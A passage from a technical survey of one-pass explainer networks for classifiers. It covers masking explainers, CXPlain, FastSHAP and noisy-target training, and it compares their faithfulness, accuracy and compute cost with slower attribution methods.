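In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained an explainer that returns a separate mask for every class in a single pass. The 2017 network has to run once for each class, and the network of Żołna and colleagues doesn't distinguish classes. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues explained two frozen classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on VOC-2007, which has 20 classes, and the larger COCO-2014. Photographs in both datasets often show several kinds of object. Their explainer is DeepLabV3, a network designed for segmentation, which means assigning each pixel to an object. They trained it from random weights so that it wouldn't start with knowledge learned from human-drawn outlines.

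Call the mask for class $c$ $s_c$, and the set of classes that the labels list for the image $Y$. Training merges the masks of the listed classes into a target mask $m$ by taking the highest value at each pixel, and merges all other masks into a non-target mask $n$ in the same way. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda_e \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_{tv} \mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

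The classification term applies to the kept region on a black background. With $p = f(m \odot x)$ and $C$ for the number of classes,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{C} \Big[ \sum_{c \in Y} \log p_c + \sum_{c \notin Y} \log (1-p_c) \Big]$$

The classifier should find every listed class in the kept region and no other. The entropy term applies to the remainder, where $\tilde p = f((1-m) \odot x)$ should be as uniform as possible:

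$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c$$

The area term penalizes the average values $A(m)$ and $A(n)$ of the two merged masks and adds a measure $B$ that keeps the mask of each listed class within limits:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = A(m) + A(n) + \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{c \in Y} B(s_c)$$

$B$ is computed by sorting the mask values from highest to lowest. The top share $a$ should equal 1, everything beyond a larger share $b$ should equal 0, and $B$ is the average deviation from these two targets. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, a sharp mask over a quarter of the image gives $B = 0$, while one over 60% of it gives $B = 0.2$. A mask with the value 0.25 everywhere has the same average as the first mask but gives $B = 0.225$, so $B$ also favours mask values near 0 or 1.

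The smoothness term sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in $m$ and $n$, whereas Dabkowski and Gal squared them. Squaring penalises a gradual edge less than a sharp one. Spreading the drop from 1 to 0 over ten equal steps reduces the squared penalty from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the absolute penalty unchanged, so the absolute penalty does not favour blurred outlines.

Stalder and colleagues compared their masks with human-drawn outlines on 210 VOC images and 1,000 COCO images. In the table, accuracy is the average pixelwise agreement with the outline, and overlap is intersection over union. iGOS++ runs a gradient search for each image, and "2017 loss" is Dabkowski and Gal's objective applied to the new explainer's architecture.

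| Method | VOC, VGG-16: accuracy | VOC, VGG-16: overlap | COCO, ResNet-50: accuracy | COCO, ResNet-50: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New explainer | 74.6 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 27.4 |
| 2017 loss | 59.6 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 30.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.5 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 24.8 |
| RISE | 57.0 | 28.6 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.9 | 35.0 | 56.9 | 29.8 |
| iGOS++ | 70.2 | 24.1 | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| Empty mask | 66.3 | 0 | 70.4 | 0 |
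| Whole image | 33.7 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

On VOC with VGG-16, the explainer has the highest accuracy and close to the highest overlap. Its results on COCO with ResNet-50 are much weaker, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that this pair was the hardest to train. On that pair, an empty mask has higher accuracy than every method, and a mask covering the whole image has better overlap than the explainer's masks. The 2017 loss tends to produce masks that spill over object borders. Stalder and colleagues left some of its settings at the values printed in the 2017 paper. If these included the area weight of 0.001, which was probably transposed, that alone could explain the oversized masks.

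A third measure, adapted from the crop metric, gives better scores to small masks that still leave the classifier confident. iGOS++ scored best for all four pairs of classifier and dataset, and Grad-CAM beat the explainer for three. Stalder and colleagues reply that this measure disadvantages their method because the method also aims to mark less important regions. This is the only one of their segmentation measures that runs the classifier on the masked image.

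To test whether the masks are specific to a class, Stalder and colleagues applied the mask for one class to pictures of another and recorded VGG-16's confidence, averaged over nine thresholds for turning the mask into zeros and ones. On unmasked pictures of cats, confidence in "cat" was 72.8%. It was 60.6% with the cat mask and only 6.3% with the dog mask, close to the 5% expected from an even guess among 20 classes. With Grad-CAM, the corresponding figures were 43.7% and 9.0%. The masks from the 2017 loss hardly separate the two animals, since confidence was 72.6% with the cat mask and 59.2% with the dog mask. The explainer did worst on bottles, which VGG-16 has trouble recognizing. Confidence with its bottle mask was 15.3%, compared with 16.1% for Grad-CAM and 18.7% for RISE.

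The explainer took 8 seconds to process the 210 VOC images with VGG-16, compared with about 75 minutes for RISE and almost six hours for extremal perturbations on the same graphics card. Training took up to 12 hours on VOC and two days on COCO. With 12 hours of training included, the explainer takes less total time than extremal perturbations after roughly 420 images, and less than RISE after 2,000. But Grad-CAM took only 11 seconds and needs no training, so the explainer would have to process about three million images to save time, and the main reason to choose it over Grad-CAM has to be the quality of its masks.

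### Outlining objects or explaining the classifier

At test time this explainer takes only the photograph as input. If it had simply learned to outline cats, dogs and cars wherever they appear, it would still do well on localization and segmentation. It would also pass the test with swapped class masks, since applying the cat mask leaves a recognizable cat and applying an empty dog mask leaves a black picture.

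The loss makes this outcome quite possible. The area term requires the mask of every listed class to fill at least a share $a$ of the image and pushes the masks of all other classes towards zero. Neither requirement involves the classifier, so the explainer can learn from the labels alone which objects are present. Stalder and colleagues observed a few cases in which the strongest mask did not belong to the classifier's top class, and suggest that the explainer "might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier itself". Such a mask is faulty as an explanation because it shows evidence for a prediction that the classifier did not make.

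The classification term also uses the labels. Its formula compares the classifier's output on the masked image with the correct answer, although Stalder and colleagues describe it as matching the output on the original image. The two are equivalent only where the classifier is right. If the classifier mistakes a vase for a bottle, a target mask that hides the vase lowers the loss. Stalder and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier performs very well on its training images, and suggest using its predictions instead of the labels when it makes many false detections.

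Their interpretation of another result has a similar problem. Masking the VOC images lowered ResNet-50's F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 78.2 to 73.2. They suggest that the classifier may have lost background cues it depended on, or that black backgrounds confuse it. If the first suggestion is right, the masks were not faithful, because a faithful mask would have kept those cues.

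Żołna and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a masking network can learn to find objects in general. They trained networks on some of ImageNet's classes and tested them on others that neither the masking network nor the classifier had been trained on. With 800 training classes, the localization error was 37.4% to 38.0% on groups of familiar classes and 37.9% to 40.0% on groups of new ones. Even a network trained on all 1,000 classes had an error of 39.0% on the hardest of those groups. With only 200 training classes, the gap was wider, with errors of 41.3% on familiar classes and 45.0% to 48.1% on new ones. This is a success for a method meant to find objects, but it means that a masking network can localize an object well without having learned how a classifier recognizes its class.

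Some of the masks from Stalder and colleagues appear to follow the classifier. For animals they often cover only the head, which would not be expected of a segmentation network. One train mask includes the tracks, and slower methods that query the classifier about that picture mark the tracks too. This is the most convincing example because the other methods confirm it independently. In another picture, VGG-16 gives "bottle" a probability of over 60% and the explainer produces a clear bottle mask, although there is no bottle. However, any network trained on the same labels might mistake the same thing for a bottle. In a third picture, the explainer marks the bars below a horse, while four other methods concentrate on the objects themselves. In a summary for their institute, Stalder and colleagues write that the explainer highlights biases and errors in datasets, but a handful of pictures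 is weak evidence for that.

Randomization checks are a more systematic test. They compare a method's masks for the original classifier with its masks for a classifier that has randomized weights or was trained on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) explains that if the masks stay similar, the method can't help anyone debug the model. Stalder and colleagues cite such tests as a reason to distrust older methods, but neither they nor Żołna and colleagues ran them on their own explainers.

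Phang and colleagues ran both versions, and their masks passed. But because their masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, a pure segmentation network built on the same activations would have passed too. The tests are also imperfect for other methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that an explanation can score well because it contains random noise. Randomizing layers from the output downwards also leaves some statistics of the activations almost unchanged, so a noise-free explanation may justifiably stay somewhat similar to the original.

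The test is simpler for the SEAMS search because the search starts anew for every image. Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all the classifier's weights with random ones and reran the search on 100 ImageNet images. The old and new masks had an average intersection over union of only 0.042. The equivalent test for an explainer network requires training it again from scratch against the changed classifier, which would have taken Stalder and colleagues up to 12 more hours on VOC.

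A random classifier is an easy test case for an explainer, since it recognizes nothing. A harder test would compare two equally accurate classifiers that use different evidence. The two-copy dataset from Żołna and colleagues would work well for this. One classifier would learn to use the left copy and the other the right, and a separate explainer would be trained against each. A faithful explainer would mark only the copy that its classifier uses, while a network that has learned to find objects would mark both.

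A planted cue would bring the test closer to practice. One could add a small coloured square to most training pictures of horses and confirm that the classifier labels pictures without horses as "horse" when they contain the square. A faithful horse mask would then cover the square. An explainer trained with labels could learn the link between the square and horses without the classifier, so a second explainer should be trained as a control on the same pictures, but against a classifier that ignores the square. If both explainers mark the square, they learned it from the labels. None of the three papers tried a planted cue or trained explainers against classifiers known to use different evidence.

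## Networks that predict importance scores, 2019 to 2024

An importance score measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction. Some importance scores have an exact mathematical definition, so a slow method can compute the correct scores, and their distance from a one-pass network's output measures the amortization gap directly. Researchers could not test the masking networks of 2017 to 2022 this strictly, because they had no correct mask to compare against. Those networks' objectives combine several penalties with hand-chosen weights, and even a long search may miss the mask with the lowest loss.

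### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest score measures how much worse a classifier does without one feature. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, trained a network to predict this score. Write $\varepsilon(x)$ for the classifier's loss on input $x$, given the correct label, and $\varepsilon(x_{\setminus i})$ for its loss after replacing feature $i$ with zero or with its average over the dataset. The target score $\omega_i$ is the feature's share of the total increase in loss:

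$$\Delta_i = \varepsilon(x_{\setminus i}) - \varepsilon(x), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}$$

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on the complete input, 0.5 without the first feature, 0.2 without the second and 0.1 without the third. The increases are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the features' shares of the total increase are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The explainer network predicts these shares from the input alone. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target shares and the predicted ones.

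CXPlain does not need to pass gradients through the classifier, so unlike the masking network of Dabkowski and Gal, it also works with decision trees and with models accessible only through their outputs.

For an input with $p$ features, computing the targets takes $p+1$ runs of the classifier. Schwab and Karlen recommend grouping neighbouring pixels into patches, which keeps $p$ small and makes the targets more informative, since removing a single pixel rarely changes a prediction. The shares for a new image can also be computed directly in $p+1$ runs, so the explainer saves classifier runs only after it has explained more new images than its training set contains. Schwab and Karlen point out that anyone who has the correct label can skip the network and use the computed shares. The network's other advantage is that it needs no label after training.

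The explanations get worse when the classifier is wrong, as they do with the masking networks that learn from labels. In the photograph of sheep where ResNet-50 detects a cow, removing the black sheep would probably lower the loss. That would make the black sheep's $\Delta_i$ negative, so the shares would no longer all lie between 0 and 1.

Duplicated evidence is a more basic problem. If a classifier can recognize the object from either half of a two-copy image like those of Żołna and colleagues, removing either copy alone leaves the loss unchanged. The measured increase in loss is therefore zero for both copies, although together they contain all the evidence.

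Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two classifiers, one that tells handwritten eights from threes and one that tells gorillas from zebras. For each classifier, they took 100 test images, removed the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest (the top 10% for digits and 30% for photographs), and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. On the digits, CXPlain did about as well as DeepSHAP, a fast approximation designed for neural networks. On the photographs, it beat LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses around each input. The test resembles the way CXPlain computes its targets, so it may favour CXPlain.

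The CXPlain paper also prefers CXPlain's map for one picture of a gorilla because the map concentrates on the animal, whereas LIME and another slow method also mark the wall behind it. But the paper did not check whether the classifier used the wall. If the classifier did, CXPlain's map is less faithful than the other two.

CXPlain can also estimate the uncertainty of its scores. Schwab and Karlen trained several explainers, each on examples sampled at random with replacement from the training set. The median of their scores is the final score, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile shows the uncertainty. They tested this on the digits by comparing the explainers' ranking of the pixels with a ranking by true effect on the classifier. Wider ranges correlated with larger ranking errors. The correlation appeared with five explainers and was stronger with 100.

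The width of the range measures how much the explainers disagree, so it cannot reveal an error they all share. For example, they would all give duplicated evidence low scores because they learn from the same kind of target.

### Shapley values

Shapley values handle duplicated evidence better because they measure a feature's contribution alongside every possible subset of the other features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the classifier's probability for a class as the payoff.

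Imagine revealing the features of an image one at a time in random order, and recording how much the probability changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Write $v(S)$ for the probability when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, and $d$ for the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big)$$

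The sum runs over all sets that leave out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the set. The weights give every set size the same total influence.

For the image with two copies, suppose the probability is 0.5 with nothing visible and 0.9 with either copy or both. The left copy raises the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The right copy also gets 0.2, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction with all features and the prediction with none, a property called efficiency. A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero, and one that counts against the class gets a negative score.

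The difficulty is the number of sets. With 12 features there are 4,096 of them, which a computer can handle, but an image divided into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$. A widely used method called KernelSHAP therefore works with a sample. It relies on an older result that the Shapley values are the only solution to a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p} \Big( v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

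In words, one looks for scores whose sum over any set comes as close as possible to the change in probability from revealing that set. The constraint is efficiency. The distribution $p$ leaves out the empty and the complete set and favours very small and very large ones:

$$p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With 196 patches, sets of one patch are drawn about 49 times as often as sets of 98. KernelSHAP draws sets from $p$, runs the model on each and solves the problem for that sample. Its estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows, but it has to repeat the process for every image.

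### FastSHAP

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network on the same least-squares problem. The network $g_\theta$ takes an input $x$ and returns a score for every feature and every class $y$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{y} \, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p} \Big( v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_{\theta,i}(x,y) \Big)^2$$

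By default, $v_{x,y}(S)$ is the probability that a surrogate model fitted to the classifier assigns to class $y$ when given only the features in $S$. In each training step, the program draws an image, a class and a random set of features. It compares the sum of the network's scores for those features with the change in the surrogate's output. Then it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference, without using correct Shapley values.

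A single random set gives a very noisy gradient, so Jethani and colleagues compute the loss for all classes at once and, on tabular data, draw 32 to 64 sets per input. They also pair each set with its complement, the features it leaves out, which made the scores more accurate on all four of their tabular datasets.

The loss does not use the correct label either. The surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, and training covers all classes equally. For the photograph of sheep, one could compute FastSHAP's scores for "cow" and expect the black sheep to stand out. CXPlain's targets and the masking networks that learn from labels do not provide scores for incorrect classes in this way.

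### Why the best possible network is exact

The loss is an average with one term for each pair of image and class. A network flexible enough to set its scores independently for every image minimizes the average by minimizing each term. If its scores also satisfy efficiency, minimizing each term is exactly KernelSHAP's problem for that image and class, and the only solution is the Shapley values.

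This argument requires enough data, a network with enough capacity, and training that finds the global minimum. A large enough network has the capacity in principle, because it can approximate any continuous function, and the Shapley values change continuously with the input if the surrogate is a continuous neural network.

The efficiency constraint matters, as the image with two copies shows. With two features, the loss involves only two sets, the left copy alone and the right copy alone, and revealing either raises the probability by 0.4. Without the constraint, the best scores are 0.4 for each copy, which add up to twice the actual rise. Jethani and colleagues correct this by spreading the discrepancy evenly over the features:

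$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; g_i + \frac{1}{d} \Big( v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j} g_j \Big)$$

Here the discrepancy is −0.4, so each copy loses 0.2 and ends up with the correct value. The correction provably never moves the scores further from the Shapley values. On census data, the average distance from the correct scores was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied during training as well.

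For images they left out the correction, so the proof does not cover those networks. The ranking of the pixels should still stay the same. The distribution $p$ treats all features alike, so dropping the constraint shifts all of an image's best scores by the same amount, just as it adds 0.2 to both copies.

Even exact Shapley values usually leave some loss. For the two copies, scores of 0.2 are 0.2 below the true rise of 0.4, and further training cannot remove the resulting squared error of 0.04 without violating efficiency. The training loss therefore does not measure how far the network's scores are from the correct ones, and measuring that distance requires the slow method.

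### Accuracy on tabular data

Jethani and colleagues ran this comparison on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, including census records and the finances of companies at risk of bankruptcy. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and used the result as the correct answer. Then they counted how many model evaluations the slow methods needed to match one pass of FastSHAP on the news, census and bankruptcy datasets:

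| Slow method | Evaluations needed per input |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sets | 250–1,000 |
| Random orders of features | 300–1,000 |
| Random orders, improved sampling | 200–500 |

On the census data, the network's total error over 12 features was 0.086, or about 0.007 per feature on a probability scale, which is small for many purposes. Waiting longer does not reduce this error, whereas slower methods keep improving with more evaluations. A user who can run several thousand evaluations for one important decision will get more accurate scores from a slow method, and with 12 features can compute them exactly.

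The advantage does not depend on using a surrogate. On a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, Jethani and colleagues also tried filling in missing features with random values from the data or with fixed typical values. With all three approaches, the slow methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations to match the explainer network.

These figures measure the error between the network's scores and the exact Shapley values of the chosen $v$. When $v$ is a surrogate that imitates the classifier badly, both the slow method and the network explain the surrogate rather than the classifier, and comparing their scores does not reveal the problem. A small amortization gap is therefore not enough to make the scores faithful to the classifier.

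### The mixed result on images

Jethani and colleagues considered exact Shapley values too expensive to compute for images, so they used inclusion and exclusion curves. These resemble insertion and deletion, except that the test uses a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images to reproduce the original classifier's output. The curves show how often this classifier still predicts the original top class as one adds or removes the most important of 196 patches. A high area under the curve (AUC) is good for inclusion and a low one for exclusion. The table gives results for 1,000 images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, along with computing times in minutes:

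| Method | Exclusion AUC | Inclusion AUC | Training | Explaining 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 146.49 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 73.22 | 586.12 |
| KernelSHAP, zero fill | 0.68 | 0.77 | none | 1,089.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | none | 0.30 |
| CXPlain | 0.60 | 0.72 | 93.00 | 0.04 |

FastSHAP clearly beats KernelSHAP with the same surrogate on exclusion, but does worse on inclusion. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where FastSHAP scores 0.42 against KernelSHAP's 0.54 on exclusion (lower is better) and 0.78 against 0.86 on inclusion (higher is better). Both methods estimate the Shapley values of the same surrogate, so with perfect estimates they would rank the patches identically and get the same scores. The differences therefore come entirely from estimation errors in one or both methods.

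KernelSHAP and FastSHAP may make different kinds of errors. KernelSHAP's maps are noisy, so its highest-ranked patches are probably scattered over the object. Keeping only those patches gives the classifier a sample of every part, which helps inclusion. Removing them leaves neighbouring patches that often contain similar evidence, which hurts exclusion. FastSHAP's maps are smoother and mark the object as a connected region. Removing that region takes away most of the evidence at once.

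Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it alone does well on both curves. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a method, but it doesn't show which scores are closer to the Shapley values. Exact Shapley values need not give the best result on either curve, because ranking patches by their average contribution over all sets isn't designed to find the best ten or twenty to keep.

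A later comparison suggests that another single-pass method can do better than FastSHAP, at least under favourable conditions. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) built ViaSHAP, a classifier that computes a score for every feature and adds up the scores to make its prediction. They trained it to predict well and to make the scores match its own Shapley values, then trained FastSHAP to explain the finished ViaSHAP models. On tabular data, ViaSHAP's scores were significantly closer than FastSHAP's to those from a converged KernelSHAP, and on CIFAR-10 they did better on inclusion and exclusion tests.

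During training, ViaSHAP can adjust its predictions so that their Shapley values are easy for it to compute, whereas FastSHAP explains a fixed classifier. ViaSHAP also replaces the classifier, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

### When training pays for itself

The computing times show how many images someone has to explain before FastSHAP saves time overall. Its 146.49 minutes of training include the surrogate. Compared with KernelSHAP with zero fill, which needs no training, the break-even point is

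$$n = \frac{146.49}{(1089.50 - 0.04)/1000} \approx 134 \text{ images}$$

KernelSHAP with the surrogate has to train that surrogate too, so only the remaining 73.27 minutes count against FastSHAP, and the break-even point is 125 images. Compared with Grad-CAM, the calculation looks very different:

$$n = \frac{146.49}{(0.30 - 0.04)/1000} \approx 560{,}000 \text{ images}$$

That is more than 40 times the size of Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, where training took 694 minutes, the corresponding figures are about 1,500 images against KernelSHAP and two million against Grad-CAM.

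FastSHAP is therefore worth training for anyone who wants Shapley values for more than a few hundred images. Once trained, it takes about 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with about 65 seconds for KernelSHAP with zero fill. For someone who would be satisfied with Grad-CAM, FastSHAP saves almost no time. On Imagenette it has a higher inclusion score than Grad-CAM, but the two methods' exclusion scores, 0.51 and 0.52, are within the margin of error. A smaller training set would reduce some of the work of training, and FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods with a quarter of the Imagenette training images.

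### Learning from noisy targets

CXPlain needs a computed target for every training image, while FastSHAP uses a loss that needs no targets. A third option is to train the network by regression on rough estimates, obtained by running a slow method only briefly on each image. *Stochastic Amortization* examines when the noise in these estimates averages out.

Write $\tilde a(x)$ for a random estimate of the scores for $x$, and $\bar a(x)$ for the average of such estimates over many repetitions. The expected squared error of the network's output $g(x)$ against the noisy target splits into two parts:

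$$\mathbb{E} \, \lVert g(x) - \tilde a(x) \rVert^2 = \lVert g(x) - \bar a(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E} \, \lVert \tilde a(x) - \bar a(x) \rVert^2$$

The second part is the noise in the targets. It doesn't depend on the network, so training can reduce only the first part, and the best output is $\bar a(x)$. If the slow method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, $\bar a(x)$ is the exact answer.

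A network trained on noisy estimates of importance scores can become more accurate than the estimates themselves. Suppose two nearly identical photographs show a dog whose nose has a true score of 0.3, but the estimates are 0.1 and 0.5. A network that gives similar outputs for similar images cannot match both, and the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.3, the true score. With enough capacity and training time, the network could instead memorize the noise, so the experiments stop training at the version that best predicts new noisy estimates on other images.

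Researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington tried this on Imagenette, with a vision transformer as the classifier and 196 patches per image. They computed nearly exact Shapley values for 100 images by running KernelSHAP with a million sets per image. Even when the network was trained on targets computed from only 512 sets per image, its scores were much closer to these values than the targets were. Its accuracy was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 sets.

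With equal compute, the network also had lower error than KernelSHAP for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the number of images. KernelSHAP used 2,440 sets of features per image, its default for 196 features. The network's targets used 2,257 sets per image, and the remaining compute went into training.

FastSHAP reached a similar accuracy in such comparisons. This helps interpret the mixed result on images, where Jethani and colleagues had run KernelSHAP at its default settings. Their FastSHAP scores were probably closer to the exact Shapley values than their KernelSHAP scores, despite FastSHAP's lower inclusion AUC, though the later experiment used a different classifier.

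In theory, training on noisy targets has an advantage over FastSHAP's loss when there are many features. The regression loss equals the error in the scores plus a constant from the noise. FastSHAP's loss is less closely tied to that error as the number of features grows, so a network could nearly minimize the loss and still give inaccurate scores. With 196 patches, the choice of loss made no clear difference.

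Training on noisy targets fails when the targets are biased. The researchers also trained networks on estimates from SGD-Shapley, which approaches the least-squares solution by gradient descent and has a known bias. These estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three slow methods tested, yet they produced poor networks. The squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and training averages out only the variance. For example, an unbiased method with a variance of 0.09 has a squared error of 0.09, while a method with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.05. Ideal training would remove all of the first method's error but leave 0.04 of the second's.

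Very noisy targets are a problem even when they are unbiased. For a simple linear model trained by gradient descent, the researchers prove a bound on the error that rises with the noise and falls with the number of training steps. With ten times the noise, the same guarantee can require up to ten times as many steps. The approach also worked less well for LIME scores, whose scale varies widely between images, although the network's predictions were still more accurate than its training targets.

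The number of samples the targets need for a given accuracy is hard to predict. Measuring the gap for a particular classifier still requires computing nearly exact scores for at least some of its inputs.

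## How far one-pass explanations fall short of slow ones, 2024 to 2026

The accuracy figures for FastSHAP and for networks trained on noisy targets are averages over many inputs. A network with a low average error can still produce some badly wrong explanations, and a reader can't tell from the average which ones they are. Four projects published between 2024 and 2026 examine the amortization gap in more detail, but only two compare their networks with a well-run version of the slow computation.

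### Three sources of the gap

A network with too little capacity cannot fit every input, however long it trains. For example, a classifier might have two yes-or-no features and output 1 only when both are present. If removing a feature means setting it to "no", each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear explainer predicts each score as a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant. If the four possible inputs are equally common, its best fit predicts 0.375 instead of 0.5 when both features are present, and 0.125 instead of 0 when only one is. More data would not help, but a small nonlinear network could fit all four inputs exactly. Too little data causes similar errors, since a flexible network trained on three of the four inputs can still be wrong on the fourth.

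The gap can also be large for an input unlike the training data. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses blood pressure only for patients over 80, and the explainer trains on records of patients under 70. Blood pressure never affects a prediction in those records, so the explainer learns to give it a score of 0, and it will probably do the same for an 85-year-old. KernelSHAP would run the classifier with and without that patient's blood pressure and find the effect.

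Finally, the classifier may have changed since the explainer was trained. Suppose the old classifier computes $0.6a + 0.2b$ and the new one computes $0.2a + 0.6b$, with 0 standing for a missing value. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, their correct scores change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.6, but the old explainer still returns 0.6 and 0.2. Both classifiers output 0.8 for this input, so the outdated scores still add up to the prediction, and checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

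### Flagging doubtful explanations

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, keep the one-pass explanation where it is probably good and spend extra classifier runs where it is probably poor. They propose two ways to predict which explanations are poor:

- Train 20 explainers that differ only in their random seed, and measure how much their scores for the input vary. Schwab and Karlen had used a similar ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's scores.
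- Train a small second network to predict the squared difference between the one-pass scores and the scores from a sampling method.

The user decides what share of inputs should keep the one-pass explanation, and a separate calibration set determines the threshold for that share.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on two tabular and two text datasets, using KernelSHAP with many classifier runs as the reference. The table shows the mean squared error of the one-pass scores. The last column is calculated from the other two.

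| Dataset | All inputs | Half predicted to be better | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census and toxic-text data, the half of the inputs flagged as doubtful has about eight times the error of the other half, so the overall average represents neither half well. On the news data the two halves are much closer, either because the errors are more evenly spread or because the flags are less accurate. On both text datasets, the error-predicting network ranked the inputs almost as well as a ranking by true error would.

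Individual explanations can be worse than the average for the doubtful half. In a lukewarm pizza review that the classifier labels negative, the one-pass explainer failed to highlight "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". The explanation's squared error was 0.31, almost three times the Yelp average.

### Repairing the flagged explanations

For a flagged input, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run a sampling method briefly and mix its estimate $\tilde a(x)$ with the one-pass scores $g(x)$:

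$$\hat\phi(x) = \lambda \, g(x) + (1-\lambda) \, \tilde a(x)$$

The method groups the calibration inputs by predicted error and, for each group, uses the $\lambda$ that brings the mixture closest to a second sampling run.

The mixture can be better than either ingredient. Suppose the one-pass scores have squared error $A$, the sampled scores have squared error $B$, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The error of the mixture is then $\lambda^2 A + (1-\lambda)^2 B$, which is lowest at

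$$\lambda = \frac{B}{A+B}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \quad \frac{AB}{A+B}$$

With $A = 0.06$ and $B = 0.03$, the best $\lambda$ is one third and the error falls to 0.02. On all four datasets, mixing gave a lower error than the sampled scores alone. On the news and toxic-text data, the sampled scores had a higher error than the one-pass scores.

The cost is easy to control. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs keeps the one-pass explanation and the sampling method takes $n$ classifier runs, the average cost per input is

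$$N = 1 + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

where the explainer's own pass counts as one run. A sampling method with 32 runs, applied to 20% of inputs, costs 7.4 runs on average. Text is more expensive. For a review of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), revealing the tokens in 12 random orders takes 1,201 runs, so repairing 20% of such reviews costs about 241 runs on average.

When Monteiro Paes and colleagues repaired 20% of the explanations on Yelp, the rank correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.2 to just over 0.3. The worst 4% of explanations then had a higher correlation than the worst 10% had before. When they repaired 60%, removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the classifier's accuracy almost as quickly as with the reference scores, at least for the first 30% of tokens. On the toxic-text data, their method had a lower error with about 1,000 runs per input than pure sampling did with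 about 6,000.

A correlation of 0.3 with the reference is still low, so the ranking is a poor guide to which words mattered. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since the text explainer is a linear function of each token's internal representation in the classifier. It resembles the linear explainer in the two-feature example, but its inputs already contain some information about the surrounding words.

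The flags work best against errors that also occurred in training. Like CXPlain's ensemble, the 20 explainers can all make the same error, such as a score of 0 for the 85-year-old's blood pressure. The tests included no images and no inputs from a different distribution. On tabular data, a changed classifier is even harder to detect. Neither flag runs the classifier on the new input, so the flags would be the same before and after the change. To detect the change, someone has to compute slow explanations for a random sample of recent inputs, including ones that neither flag marks as doubtful.

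### Does imitation limit quality?

In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025) argue that an explainer trained to imitate another method is "inherently capped by the quality of the proxy explanations". Their explainer, FEX, instead learns from the classifier's responses to masked inputs.

The network $g$ outputs a probability of keeping each part of the input. The program draws random masks $m$ with these probabilities and gives each one a reward:

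$$c(m,x) = \frac{f(m \odot x)}{K_m}$$

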